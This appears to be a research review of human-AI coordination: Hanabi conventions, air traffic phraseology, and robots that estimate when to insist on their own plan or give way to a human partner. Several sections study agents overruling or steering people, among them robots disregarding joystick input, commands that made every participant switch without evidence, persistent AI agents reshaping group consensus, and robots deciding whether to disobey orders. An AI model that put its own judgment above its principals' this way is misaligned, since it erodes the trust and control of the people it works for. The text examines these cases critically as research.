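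Real tasks also have labels that people can use to coordinate, and the lever game leaves these out. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) numbers the levers so that language models can choose among them, but gives each player a different random numbering so that they can't coordinate on a number that stands out. Suppose that, with shared labels, half of all people would pull lever 1 and 40 per cent would pull the odd lever. Lever 1 would then earn 0.5 points on average and the odd lever only 0.36, so an agent that ignored the labels would do worse.

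### How people rate them as partners

An agent can score well with strangers and still be frustrating to play with. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, whose hand-written rules follow common human conventions. The researchers varied the order and did not tell players which agent was which.

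Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, although a study this small could miss a real difference. But in their ratings, players clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more, understood it better and felt that it understood them better. The three people who reached 24 points in a game with the Other-Play agent all strongly preferred SmartBot. One of them had earned 70 points in total with the Other-Play agent and 35 with SmartBot.

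The 19 more experienced players rated the Other-Play agent lower than the 10 novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about equally. Experience was significantly associated with higher scores, but only in games with SmartBot. This makes sense if experienced players have firm expectations about what a hint means, because those expectations help only when the partner shares them. One player complained that the Other-Play agent threw cards away after receiving information about them.

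The same laboratory later tested eight agents with 241 people (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*). Off-Belief agents, which learned by reinforcement, received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, so people evidently don't object to every agent trained that way. People rated the Other-Play agent about as low as SmartBot, whereas the earlier study had found a clear preference for SmartBot. The earlier study's players were mostly experienced, which may explain the difference.

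The team's score predicted these ratings only weakly, with a correlation of 0.20 excluding an agent that moved at random. Obvious blunders seem to have mattered too. Players could press a button when a partner's move looked questionable, and 43 per cent of the presses that came after the AI played a card were for a card that the AI's available information already showed to be unplayable. An agent meant to be easy to understand should therefore avoid moves that look senseless under any convention.

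### Conventions that people teach

Hanabi players can get more information from a hint if they agree on its meaning beforehand. The H-Group, an online community founded in February 2016, publishes its conventions. According to its *About* page, members agree on them at the start of a game. The group asks newcomers to spend an hour on *The Beginner's Guide*, which introduces the "chop", a player's oldest unhinted card. The guide also distinguishes play clues, which mean that a card is playable, from save clues, which mean that the player should not discard a card.

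Someone who had learned this system would misread the blue hint. He normally discards from his chop, so he doesn't expect a signal to do so. If the hint touched that card, he might take it as a signal to keep it, the opposite of what the woman meant.

Other conventions in the system let a player infer something about cards that a hint didn't touch. Suppose the red pile has reached 1 in a three-player game, and Anna hints that Carl's red 3 is playable. Ben can see that the red 2 is still missing, so he infers that he must have it. According to the group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, he should first try any hinted card that could be the red 2. If he has none, he plays his unhinted cards from left to right until the red 2 appears, a move players call a finesse.

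Off-Belief agents learn to avoid arbitrary conventions, but they also miss some of the standard ones. Fukushima and Puphal (2026) compared agents at five levels with people from the platform where the H-Group plays in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*. The people had a larger convention gap than any of the agents, mainly because they could use hints that pointed to a card other than the ones they touched.

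In *the depth of hanabi*, Chen (2023) describes learning the H-Group's conventions for Hanabi. He and his friends used to take a hint to mean "play everything it touches" and guess at the rest, and they rarely got a perfect score. The conventions removed most of the guesswork, and his win rate rose sharply, though he was also gaining experience. He says strong players break the conventions when a hard game demands it, but he warns that a hint that is best in theory can still lose the game if a teammate fails to work it out.

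What counts as standard depends on the partner. To Chen's old friends, a finesse would have been as obscure as the blue hint. The H-Group deals with this by sorting its conventions into levels. Newer players name a level before the game, and everyone keeps to it. The H-Group's *Learning Path* urges advanced players not to show newer players harder moves too soon. An AI partner could likewise ask, before the game starts, which conventions a person knows.

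### Standard phrases in air traffic control

Pilots and controllers change partners constantly and often have different first languages. The International Civil Aviation Organization therefore publishes standard phrases for radio communication, which many national authorities expand or adapt. The *Pilots/Air Traffic Controllers Phraseology Study* (2011), by the airlines' trade association IATA, calls standard phrases one of the most important factors in communication. It explains that they make exchanges quicker and leave less room for misunderstanding.

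Non-standard phrases are common in aviation. In a survey of 2,070 pilots and 568 controllers, reported by Travelers United, 44 per cent of the pilots said they encountered such phrases at least once per flight. More than half of respondents described specific problems they considered threats. For example, a controller may say "turn to heading zero four zero" instead of "turn heading zero four zero", and a pilot may hear "to" as "two".

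The Flight Safety Foundation reports that a survey of pilots and controllers identified slang in place of standard phrases as a leading source of communication errors. The Foundation adds that accident investigations rarely cite such problems as a cause. The survey records what respondents remember and believe, so it can't show how many errors non-standard phrases produce.

The case for keeping to a standard convention depends on how much harm a single error could do. Suppose a shorter phrase saves one second, but misunderstanding it does as much harm as losing 1,000 seconds. The phrase is worth using only if listeners misunderstand it less than once in a thousand uses. If a misunderstanding could cause a collision, the acceptable rate is far lower.

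*Non-Standard Phraseology* notes that a carefully considered departure from the standard can improve safety by solving a particular problem, but the benefit has to outweigh the risk of confusing pilots or controllers who don't know the new phrase. An improvised phrase hasn't had that scrutiny, even if the two people using it understand each other perfectly.

### The cost to people outside the pair

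Michael Schober and Herbert Clark (1989) had a director describe tangrams to a matcher while an overhearer, who could only listen, tried to arrange the same figures. Overhearers who listened from the beginning heard everything the matcher heard but placed fewer figures correctly. Those who started listening in the third round did even worse.

The matcher could ask a question whenever a description confused him, and the director moved on once he understood. Overhearers could not ask her to wait, so descriptions that the matcher understood sometimes left them confused, even though they had the same information.

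In a larger team, other members are often overhearers. If a person and an AI agent invent a name in a group conversation, the others may see it without understanding it. A transcript may not be enough to explain it. The vision-language models that Tan and colleagues tested did learn names from other people's transcripts, but those transcripts included the correct answer for each earlier message. A colleague who takes over a task, or reads its records a year later, may find the name but not what it refers to.

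Suppose a person and an AI agent are sorting customer complaints, and the person starts calling complaints that keep coming back "boomerangs". If the name saves five seconds per use, using it 40 times saves the pair 200 seconds. Five colleagues later read the agent's notes. If each has a one in ten chance of misunderstanding the word and wasting 20 minutes, the expected loss is 600 seconds, three times what the pair saved.

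The agent can avoid most of that loss without rejecting her word. It can say "boomerang" to her and write "repeat complaint" in the notes, or define "boomerang" the first time it appears there. In Hawkins and colleagues' partner-and-community model, people track what one partner understands separately from what a stranger would. But an agent can use two vocabularies only if it can address the audiences separately. In three-player Hanabi, every player receives every hint, so two players can't use a private code without the third seeing it.

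### When the standard is worth more

Consider a person who has her own convention but also knows a standard one and will use it if the agent does. The standard earns *s* points a round from the start. Her own convention earns a higher amount, *v*, but only after the agent has spent *k* failed rounds learning it, each of which costs *c* points. Over *r* rounds, learning her convention earns more than the standard if

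v(r − k) − ck > sr

or equivalently if

r > k(v + c)/(v − s)

The standard convention is better for short tasks and for tasks where a misreading loses many points. If the human's convention earns 6 points a round, the standard earns 4, and the agent fails two rounds while learning, then learning is worthwhile only when the task lasts more than six rounds, assuming a failed round scores zero. If each failure loses 10 points, the task has to last more than 16 rounds.

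Turnover favors the standard convention, as a short task does. Suppose each failure still loses 10 points. Over 30 rounds with one partner, the agent earns 148 points by learning her convention and 120 by using the standard. If three partners with different conventions each stay for ten rounds, the agent has to learn three times and earns 84 points in total, while using the standard still earns 120.

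When several people have to understand the same signal, the chance that at least one of them misreads it rises with each person. If each of four teammates independently reads a private signal correctly 90 per cent of the time, all four get it right only 66 per cent of the time. With a standard signal that each reads correctly 99 per cent of the time, all four get it right 96 per cent of the time.

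## When should an agent give way to a partner who will not change?

Steering a partner towards a better convention is worthwhile only if she switches soon enough, and the agent has to judge whether she will while failed rounds accumulate. The roboticist Stefanos Nikolaidis and various co-authors have built robots that estimate how readily a person gives in, then insist or give way accordingly.

### A model of how readily people switch

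The robots use the bounded-memory adaptation model, which Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues introduced in *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation*. In the model, a person follows one way of doing the task at a time. She judges which way the robot is following from its last *k* moves and ignores anything earlier. If the robot's way differs from hers, then before her next move:

- she switches to the robot's way with probability α;
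- she keeps to her own with probability 1 − α.

The number α is the person's adaptability. Someone with α = 0 never switches, someone with α = 1 switches after one disagreement, and someone with α = 0.25 switches after four disagreements on average.

A robot can misjudge whether a person is adapting if it underestimates how many steps the person remembers. In a pilot study with 30 people, the robot assumed that people remember only one step. Sometimes the person and the robot each switched to the other's way at the same moment. When the person then went back to her original way, the robot had just adopted it, so the program counted her as adapting when she was insisting on her own way. This happened in 23 per cent of the samples, and some people were very dissatisfied with the robot. A memory of three steps described people's behaviour in that task better.

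The robot has to estimate α for each new person. It assigns probabilities to five possible values (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1) and updates them by Bayes' rule. Suppose each starts at 20 per cent. If the person insists after a clear disagreement, the robot multiplies each probability by 1 − α and rescales, which gives 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 per cent. The average α drops from 0.5 to 0.25, and it drops to 0.17 if the person insists again. If the person had switched after the first disagreement, the average would have risen to 0.75.

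### Estimating the goal and the adaptability together

In Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017), in *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, the person uses a joystick to direct a robot arm that clears two bottles off a table. Suppose she wants the left bottle first, but the right one is the better choice, perhaps because the left one is too heavy for the arm. The robot can't simply read her goal from her last input, since pushing the joystick forward fits both bottles and people sometimes overshoot. It therefore keeps a joint belief about her adaptability α and her current goal *g*:

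b′(α, g′) ∝ P(input | g′) × Σ P(g′ | g, α, robot's move) × b(α, g)

Here b(α, g) is what the robot believed before the latest step. The first factor measures how well the new goal explains the person's latest input. The middle factor, the switching rule, is the chance that a person with adaptability α went from goal *g* to goal *g′* after seeing the robot's move. The robot sums over every goal she might have had before, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

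Suppose the robot moves right, and the human then switches from pushing left to pushing right. The robot becomes more confident that she now wants the bottle on the right and that she is adaptable. If she had been pushing right from the beginning, the robot would learn little about her adaptability from the same input.

The switching rule also accounts for her uncertainty about the robot's goal. If the arm moves straight ahead and she thinks it is equally likely to be heading for either bottle, her chance of switching is only α/2.

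### How long insisting pays

When two partners carry a table, disagreement has a cost of its own, because the table stays where it is. The joystick, however, doesn't move the arm directly, so a robot that cared only about reaching the better bottle could ignore the person altogether. To prevent this, Nikolaidis and colleagues added a penalty for each step before the arm reaches a bottle:

penalty = 0.32 × (probability, from her point of view, that the robot is pursuing a different goal from hers)

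The robot earns 11 points for reaching the better bottle and 10 for the other. The penalty represents the trust the robot loses by overruling its partner.

If the person never changes, and ignoring the planner's discount on later rewards, reaching the better bottle after *n* steps of open disagreement is worth 11 − 0.32n. This is 10.04 after three steps and 9.72 after four, so insisting is worthwhile for at most three steps. The robot should therefore give way to a stubborn person when it is far from the better bottle, but carry on when it is nearly there. In simulations, the robot earned slightly more than 10 points on average even with users whose α was zero. Some of these users moved forward at first, so the arm was already close to the better bottle by the time the robot identified them as stubborn.

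If she might change, the expected number of disagreements is 1/α when there is no limit on the number of steps. Insisting then costs 0.32/α on average and gains one point, so it pays only if α exceeds 0.32. A limit makes insisting more attractive, because the disagreement has to end when the arm arrives. With *N* steps to go, the expected number of disagreements is

(1 − (1 − α)ᴺ) / α

For α = 0.25 and five steps, this is 3.05, so the agent loses 0.98 points by insisting, which is barely worthwhile. With six steps it loses 1.05 points, and insisting is no longer worthwhile.

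A robot that is unsure of α can also insist for one step and then reconsider. Far from the bottles, insisting for one more step loses 0.32 points but gains one point if she switches, so the robot should do it only while the average α is above 0.32. In the example with five equally likely values, the average starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.25 after one refusal, so the robot should insist once and then follow her. Other agents learn when to test a partner instead of calculating it from a model like this.

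These thresholds depend on the size of the penalty, which Nikolaidis and colleagues chose rather than measured. If the penalty were 0.16, insisting would be worthwhile for up to six steps with a stubborn partner, and for any number of steps if α were above 0.16.

In the two-convention game, the human's convention earned 6 points a round and the alternative earned 10. The game needs no such penalty because a mismatch already earns nothing. Over ten rounds, an agent that always plays the 10-point convention does better than one that always follows the human if α exceeds about 0.23. With only three rounds left, it does better only if α exceeds about 0.83.

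### The bottle-clearing experiment

Nikolaidis and colleagues had 51 people do the bottle task three times each with one of three robots. The fixed robot always went for the bottle the person had not chosen, the following robot helped the person reach the one they wanted, and the adaptive robot used the model.

Of the 16 people with the adaptive robot, 12 changed to the other bottle in at least one trial, and nine did so in the last trial. Only one of those who changed gave a reason unrelated to the robot's behaviour. Of the 17 people with the following robot, only two changed goals, so the adaptive robot evidently caused most of the switching.

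The fixed robot's team earned the most, then the adaptive robot's team, then the team whose robot followed the human. The adaptive team's results differed significantly from those of both other teams. The fixed robot's team was almost certain to come first, because the measure counted only which bottle the arm reached and left out the penalty for disagreement.

On a five-point scale, people gave the adaptive robot an average of 3.94 for trust and 3.91 for how well they had collaborated. Both ratings were significantly higher than those for the fixed robot. The following robot had the highest trust rating, but neither its trust rating nor its collaboration rating differed significantly from the adaptive robot's. With so few people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate loss of trust.

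The experimenters warned people in the other two groups, but not those with the fixed robot, that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. Surprise may therefore explain some of the distrust in the fixed-robot group.

### What people learn when a robot gives way

The model's first test was an online task with 69 people. Each person had to turn a table with a robot called HERB before the two carried it out of a room. It was better for the robot to face the door, because its sensor could then detect the exit. The person chose a direction by clicking a button, and the table turned only if the robot chose the same direction.

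With the adaptive robot, 57 per cent of people switched to the better arrangement. Only 26 per cent did so after cross-training, a method in which the person and the robot swap roles so the robot can learn the person's preference. People trusted the adaptive robot more than one that never gave way, although the difference was barely significant (p = 0.048) and satisfaction did not differ. One person who would not switch called the robot that never gave way "stubborn". Some of the people who would not switch with the adaptive robot wrote that it had understood which way they wanted to go.

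A person may trust a robot more after it gives way once, and Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017), in *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, expected this trust to make the person readier to follow the robot next time. They had 43 people do the table task in two parts, and in the second part the robot tried again to get them to do the task its way. Trust rose among those who had refused in the first part, but only 13 per cent of them switched in the second. Their confidence in their own ability had also risen, probably because their way of doing the task had worked.

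In another experiment, 58 people carried the table and then had to pass the robot in a hallway. Seventy-nine per cent of those who had insisted on their own way with the table insisted again in the hallway. Some explained that they had learned to expect the robot to give way, and one wrote, "I knew that the robot would change if I stood my ground." Only half of those who had adapted to the robot with the table did so again in the hallway. They had never seen the robot give way, so they had less reason to expect it to.

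The same thing happened in a driving simulator. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) had 30 people drive while a robot car tried to merge into their lane, 20 times in a row with each of three controllers. When the robot car was predictable and accommodating, people increasingly refused to let it in. When it was unpredictable and assertive, they yielded, but their median trust rating was 2 out of 7, compared with 5 for the accommodating car. The third controller switched between these styles depending on how recent merges had gone. It got people to yield about as much as the assertive one did, with a median trust rating of 3.

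The assertive car was also designed to be hard to predict, so its low rating reflects more than people's reaction to insistence. A driver who refuses to give way also gets ahead of the other car, whereas a person who sticks to her own Hanabi signal takes nothing from her partner. If her convention is nearly as good as the alternative, teaching her to expect the agent to give way does little harm. If it is much worse, that expectation matters more, because each concession makes the agent's next attempt to change the convention less likely to work.

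### Proposing a change out loud

All these robots tried to influence people through movement alone. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues (2017) also let the robot speak. They added a separate probability, *c*, that a person switches after a spoken command, since someone who resists the robot's movements might still respond to a request. The robot estimates both α and *c* and chooses at each step whether to act or speak.

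They tested three versions with 151 people in the table task, and later ran a follow-up with 52 people to try a firmer statement.

| What the robot could do | People who switched |
|---|---|
| Only turn the table | 60% |
| Also say "I think I know the best way of doing the task" | 79% |
| Also give a command, such as "Let's rotate the table clockwise" | 100% |
| Follow-up: also say "I know the best way of doing the task" | 90% |

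Commands worked significantly better than movement alone or the hedged statement. The differences between 60 and 79 per cent and between 79 and 90 per cent were not significant. The percentages describe each robot's whole policy, because people who switched after a single disagreement never heard the robot speak.

People trusted the robot that gave commands as much as the silent one, to within half a point on a five-point scale. Nikolaidis and colleagues could not show this for the robot that claimed to know best, and they conclude that it failed to keep people's trust. Failing to show that two ratings are equal is weaker evidence than measuring a drop, but the comments also suggest a loss of trust. One person wrote, "he thinks that he knows better than me". The firmer wording didn't help, and one person in the follow-up said they distrusted the robot because it was wrong.

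The robot's claim was true, but people had no way to check it. The robot also didn't give its simple reason, that it couldn't see the exit while facing away from the door. Nikolaidis and colleagues suggest that a more informative explanation might work better, but they did not test one. They contrast their result with an earlier driving study, in which messages such as "There is an obstacle ahead" improved people's driving. Drivers in that study could see the obstacle for themselves.

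An agent that wants to change a name or a division of labour should therefore propose something specific. The person can act on "Let's call these repeat complaints" but may argue with "my terms are clearer". If the agent gives a reason, it should be one the person can check, such as a colleague having misread "boomerang" in yesterday's notes.

The success of commands is also a reason for caution. Everyone in that group switched even though the robot had given them no evidence that its way was better, so they might have switched just as readily to a worse way.

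### When the agent may be wrong about which way is better

In the bottle task, the experimenters ensured that the robot was right by asking each person which bottle she wanted first and then assigning the higher reward to the other one. In the table task, they encouraged people to choose the worse arrangement by telling them that the table was already turned slightly towards it, and they excluded anyone who still chose the better one. These experiments show how people respond to an agent that knows better, but they cannot show how often an agent knows better than its partner.

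An agent sometimes knows things its partner doesn't. Nikolaidis, Forlizzi and colleagues (2017) argue in *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* that advanced robots have information their partners lack, and a robot is well placed to know what its own sensor can see. But a person who improvises a convention may have information too. In a game, for example, a woman may give "blue" a special meaning because a third player already uses it that way, or because she finds the alternative hard to remember.

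In the hallway experiment, the experimenters gave the robot the higher reward for taking whichever side the person preferred, so that the two would conflict. Some people would not give way because, as one put it, "you should walk on the right hand side". They were following a standard convention that the robot's rewards did not reflect.

The bottle numbers show how much such doubts matter. Let *q* be the probability that the agent is right about which way is better. Suppose that if it is right, switching gains one point, and if it is wrong, switching loses one. The expected gain is then 2q − 1, and with no limit on steps, insisting pays only if

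α > 0.32 / (2q − 1)

| Probability that the agent is right | How adaptable the partner must be |
|---|---|
| 1 | more than 0.32 |
| 0.9 | more than 0.40 |
| 0.8 | more than 0.53 |
| 0.7 | more than 0.80 |
| 0.66 or less | no value is high enough |

An agent that is 66 per cent sure should not insist even with a partner who would switch at once.

The adaptation model also treats every refusal as a sign of low adaptability and never as evidence about the task. Yet a person who has a good reason for her convention is more likely to defend it. Suppose the agent starts out 80 per cent sure that its way is better, and that she would refuse 90 per cent of the time if her convention is better and half the time if she is only used to it. After one refusal, the agent should be 69 per cent sure, and insisting is worthwhile only if α is above 0.84. After two refusals, it should be 55 per cent sure and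 give way, however adaptable she is.

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a related choice, in which a person gives orders and a robot decides whether to obey. The robot infers what she values from her orders and then does whatever best serves those values. If its model of her is correct, this robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. Obeying is the best policy if she never makes mistakes, but the robot that infers her values does better if she sometimes makes them.

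The result changes if the robot's model leaves out something she cares about. The robot then obeys less than it should, and it can do worse than if it had always obeyed. Including considerations that don't matter to her is a safer mistake. The robot becomes more obedient than it needs to be, but it still does better than one that always obeys.

Milli and colleagues also suggest how a robot might notice that its model is incomplete. If a robot adopts whichever values best explain a person's orders, it should nearly always obey the first order, because some set of values will usually make a single order the best choice. If no values in the model do so, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should lean towards obeying.

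An agent can apply the same check to a convention. Suppose it judges Hanabi signals only by how much they reveal and how rarely people misread them, and the woman's signal is worse than another on both. No weighting of the two could explain her choice, so she may be considering something that the agent is not. If the task allows it, the agent can ask her.

Otherwise, if mistakes do little harm, the agent can follow her signal for a few rounds and watch the results. Nikolaidis and colleagues similarly suggest that when a task is repeated and the robot does know better, letting the person see her way fail may be more effective than resisting it. If her way succeeds, she will probably become more confident in it, as people did in the table task. That makes her harder to steer later, but the success is also some evidence that the agent had underrated her convention.

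## How can an agent find out whether its partner can be steered?

An agent can learn how readily its partner changes by probing, or briefly departing from her convention to see what she does. The team usually loses some points while their actions don't match. The robots in the bottle and table tasks relied on a ready-made model of how people switch and had to estimate only one number, α. Other researchers have calculated how to lead a partner whose responses are known, or trained agents to discover when a probe is worth trying.

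### Leading a partner who responds to the last move

The easiest partner to steer is one who always gives the best response to what the agent did last. *Leading a Best-Response Teammate in an Ad Hoc Team* (Stone, Kaminka and Rosenschein, 2009) works out how to lead such a partner without talking. In its example, agents A and B share the payoffs below and have been earning 25 a round in the top left corner.

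| | B plays 0 | B plays 1 | B plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A plays 0** | 25 | 1 | 0 |
| **A plays 1** | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| **A plays 2** | 0 | 33 | 40 |

Both would be better off earning 40, but B may not know the payoffs or may not trust A to do its part. If A jumps straight to option 2, the team earns nothing that round, B responds with its own option 2, and they earn 40 from then on. If A goes through option 1 first, they earn 10, then 33, then 40. Compared with earning 40 every round, the jump loses 40 points and the detour loses 37, so the detour is better even though it takes a round longer to reach 40.

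If B responds to A's last three moves instead of only the last one, the jump becomes slightly better than the detour. A then has to repeat each move until it outweighs the older ones, so the jump loses 80 points and the detour loses 81.

Detours are more often the best plan when there are more options. Stone and colleagues generated 1,000 random payoff tables of each size, with a partner who remembers one move. A detour was the best plan from at least one starting point in 44 of the three-by-three tables and 928 of the ten-by-ten tables. An agent that wants to replace "boomerang" with "repeat complaint" might take a similar detour by using both terms together for a while.

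If the partner sometimes moves at random, the agent should also consider how much its own choice earns when she does. In one example, the best target is a combination worth 100 as long as the partner moves at random no more than 30 per cent of the time. At 40 per cent, the agent should aim for a combination worth 99, because its own choice in that combination earns more on average when she moves at random.

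These calculations assume that the agent knows exactly how its partner responds and that the game lasts long enough to repay the early losses. A larger team can also be harder to lead. *Leading Ad Hoc Agents in Joint Action Settings with Multiple Teammates* (Agmon and Stone, 2012) shows that one agent may be unable to bring several teammates to the best combination. In that case, the agent should lead them into the best repeating cycle of moves they can reach.

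### When a probe is worth a lost round

In the two-convention game, a match on the human's convention earns 6 points, a match on the alternative earns 10 and a mismatch earns nothing. If one mismatched round makes the human switch, an agent that leads by playing the alternative earns 10(r − 1) points over *r* rounds, while one that follows the human's convention earns 6r. Leading earns more in games of three or more rounds, with 20 points against 18 over three rounds and 90 against 60 over ten.

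Suppose the agent doesn't know whether she will switch, so it tries the alternative once and returns to her convention if she keeps to it. Over ten rounds, this probe gains 30 points if she switches and loses 6 if she doesn't. It therefore raises the expected score if the chance that she will switch is more than one in six.

| Rounds left | Gain if she switches | Loss if she never does | A probe pays if the chance that she is rigid is below |
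|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 25% |
| 5 | 10 | 6 | 63% |
| 10 | 30 | 6 | 83% |
| 20 | 70 | 6 | 92% |

These figures assume that the agent sees her next choice before making its own, as in a game where players take turns. If both choose at the same moment, the agent has to stay with the alternative for a second round to find out whether she has switched. It then loses 12 points with a rigid partner, and the limit over ten rounds falls from 83 to 71 per cent.

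One round may also be too short a test. Suppose she expects the agent to repeat its last five moves in the same proportions. She should switch once the alternative makes up more than 37.5 per cent of those moves, which takes two mismatched rounds. An agent that gave up after one would wrongly conclude that she was rigid. But if it keeps trying with someone who is rigid, it loses 6 points every round and may also lose some of that person's trust, as happened in the robot experiments.

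### Training an agent to probe

Methods such as Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi train an agent with partners who each keep to one convention. Sriraman and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way learns always to follow, because it never meets a partner who could do something better. Their method, ConventionPlay, published in October 2026, adds partners who can change:

1. Train 30 or 40 agents separately by self-play, then pair each with every other and record the scores in a cross-play table.
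2. Group the agents that do well and badly with the same partners. Each group counts as one convention.
3. Train a second set of partners, each with agents from some of the conventions but never all of them. One partner might learn to use conventions A and C, depending on what the other player does, but not B.
4. Train the final agent with the fixed partners from step 1 and the adaptable partners from step 3, without telling it which kind it has.

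The final agent has a memory, and its only reward is the team's score. Suppose convention A earns the team 6 points, convention C earns 10, and the agent's partner starts with A. The partner may always use A or may be able to switch to C, and the agent can't tell which until it tries C. After enough games with both kinds of partner, the agent learns that trying C is worthwhile, although it gets no separate reward for influencing its partner.

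Sriraman and colleagues tested the method in three games. In the first, two players try to choose the same action out of eight over 20 rounds. In the second, they move around a plane and have to meet at one of six landmarks. In the third, Task-Relay, they build an object together by one of five methods, such as welding or riveting, and lose time when they change tools.

The table gives the results when every convention had a different value, with the best score from any rival method in brackets. The most any pair could earn was 100, but even a perfect agent would score lower because many partners couldn't use the best convention.

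| | Fixed partners | Trained adaptable partners | Hand-written adaptable partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching actions | 36.6 (37.4) | 52.6 (48.1) | 17.2 (15.9) |
| Meeting at a landmark | 60.6 (56.5) | 66.1 (53.7) | 36.6 (27.9) |
| Task-Relay | 44.7 (44.3) | 53.7 (14.5) | 58.6 (24.8) |

ConventionPlay did better than every rival when paired with adaptable partners. The largest gains came in Task-Relay, where the rivals often got stuck because each player waited for the other to commit to a method. But scores in that game varied a lot between training runs.

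Sriraman and colleagues report that ConventionPlay gains 10 to 50 per cent with adaptable partners and loses 0 to 5 per cent with fixed ones. The loss was sometimes larger, as when only some of the Task-Relay methods differed in value and ConventionPlay scored 74 with fixed partners, compared with 81 for the best rival. When all the conventions were worth the same, it generally had no advantage with fixed partners, since there was no better convention to steer them towards.

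One experiment measured how long ConventionPlay probes by pairing it with a partner who always chose the least valuable action. ConventionPlay tried other actions for three to six rounds before settling on the partner's, while most rivals took one to three. Three extra rounds are a modest loss in a 20-round game but a serious one in a six-round game. Another experiment used partners who stopped adapting after a set number of rounds. The sooner a partner stopped, the smaller ConventionPlay's advantage was.

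No people took part in any of these tests. A hand-written partner in the action-matching game can play only two actions. It keeps to its usual one until the agent chooses the other, then copies that choice for the rest of the game. It can't get confused or annoyed, and it never switches back. A person might ignore the first few attempts, take them for mistakes, or switch just as the agent gives up. ConventionPlay's results are good evidence that training with adaptable partners teaches an agent to probe, but they can't show how long it should probe with a human.

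### Partners who wait for a lead

Two partners who are both willing to adapt can still fail if each waits for the other. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) trains agents for this situation in a version of Overcooked with several recipes. A divider separates the cooks, every recipe needs an ingredient from each side, and the cooks must agree on a recipe without talking. They play five games in a row together.

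Training has three levels. The first consists of hand-written cooks that each make one recipe whatever their partner does. Agents at the second level train with these cooks and learn to adapt. The final agent then trains only with second-level agents, whose policies no longer change. ConventionPlay's final agent also trains with partners that don't adapt.

The middle-level agents learned to wait for their hand-written partner to choose a recipe. When every partner could make every recipe, they committed second in about 86 per cent of games. The final agent learned to lead these middle-level agents, committing first in about 80 per cent of games. When it led, its partner's first ingredient belonged to the same recipe 84 per cent of the time.

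The NestRL agent delivered a dish in 82 per cent of games with unfamiliar, adaptable partners, compared with 63 per cent for the same network trained only with fixed cooks. Five other designs succeeded in 35 to 56 per cent of games after training with fixed cooks and in 68 to 92 per cent after nested training. The choice of training partners therefore seems to matter more than the network's design.

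In a harder version, there were six recipes and each partner could make only two. The agent learned to pick up an ingredient and hold it while watching the partner. If the partner could use that ingredient, the partner typically picked up one of its own after 12 steps, and otherwise after 29. The agent's first choice suited the partner in 87 per cent of games, probably because the agent remembered earlier games with the same partner. When the first choice was wrong, the agent changed to a suitable ingredient 61 per cent of the time, and only 21 per cent of those games succeeded. Watching the partner's response gave the agent useful information, but often too late to save the game.

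Overall, the agent succeeded in 77 per cent of these harder games, while the rivals managed 28 to 41 per cent. Biswas and colleagues gave the rivals only their usual training here, so the gap could come from nested training, the agent's design, or both.

They also tested GPT-6.1, which chose among actions such as "chop" and "deliver" without training on the game. It always succeeded with fixed cooks and succeeded in 89 per cent of games with adaptable partners who could make everything. When it had to discover what its partner could make, it succeeded in 33 per cent of games, improving from 16 per cent in the first game to 46 per cent in the fifth. A language model can evidently take the lead without special training, but it was slow to notice when a partner couldn't follow.

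Biswas and colleagues then had 25 people play ten games each with the NestRL agent and ten with a rival called PACE. People delivered a dish in 79.6 per cent of games with NestRL and 52 per cent with PACE. They rated NestRL as more adaptive and felt less rushed with it. The success rate also rose over the five games of a round with NestRL but stayed flat with PACE.

The study shows that an agent trained to lead simulated partners can settle on a plan with people who have no strong reason to prefer another. Because all the recipes gave the same reward, the study couldn't test whether the agent could get people to give up a convention for a better one.

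People may react differently when they have their own words for something and the agent keeps using its own. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, had groups of people and language models describe the same tangram for 40 rounds, with new random pairs each round. In groups that were one-third AI, the researchers told some agents to keep their own descriptions and others to adopt their partners'.

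The persistent agents reduced agreement in the group by 9.6 per cent compared with agents given neither instruction. Chen and colleagues also measured the ratio of the agents' influence on how the group thought of the shape to their influence on its vocabulary. This ratio rose from 0.60 to 1.30 with the persistent agents. With the accommodating agents, agreement did not change significantly and the ratio fell to 0.34. Chen and colleagues conclude that agents gain influence by adapting early and holding firm later. They tested agents told to persist or adapt throughout, but not agents told to adapt first and then persist, so the best order is still uncertain.

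### Telling "can't" from "won't"

A partner who ignores a probe may be unable or unwilling to change. A colour-blind Hanabi player, for instance, can't adopt a signal that depends on telling red cards from green ones. A player who is merely used to her own signal might change if the agent gave her a reason.

Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, try to work out what a partner is able to do. Abilities carry over from one task to the next, so an agent that learns them in one task can use them in another. After each task, their agent takes the following steps:

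1. It guesses a combination of abilities, such as "can chop but can't carry plates".
2. It plans how two cooks with those abilities would have done the task.
3. It compares the plan with what happened and keeps the guess if the two are similar enough.
4. After 500 guesses, it credits the partner with every ability that appears in more than half of the combinations it has kept so far.

This worked well in a simulated household where the two partners had clear reasons to prefer one plan. After five tasks, the agent made almost no mistakes about its partner's 20 abilities. The share of actions the partner had to correct fell from about 75 per cent to under 30 per cent with a fairly able partner, and to under 5 per cent with a less able one.

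In Overcooked, the agent still misjudged 18 to 20 per cent of a simulated partner's ten abilities after five tasks. It assigned fewer impossible jobs, but the number of corrections hardly changed for two of the three kinds of partner. Several plans worked equally well, and the agent couldn't tell from the partner's abilities which one she would choose.

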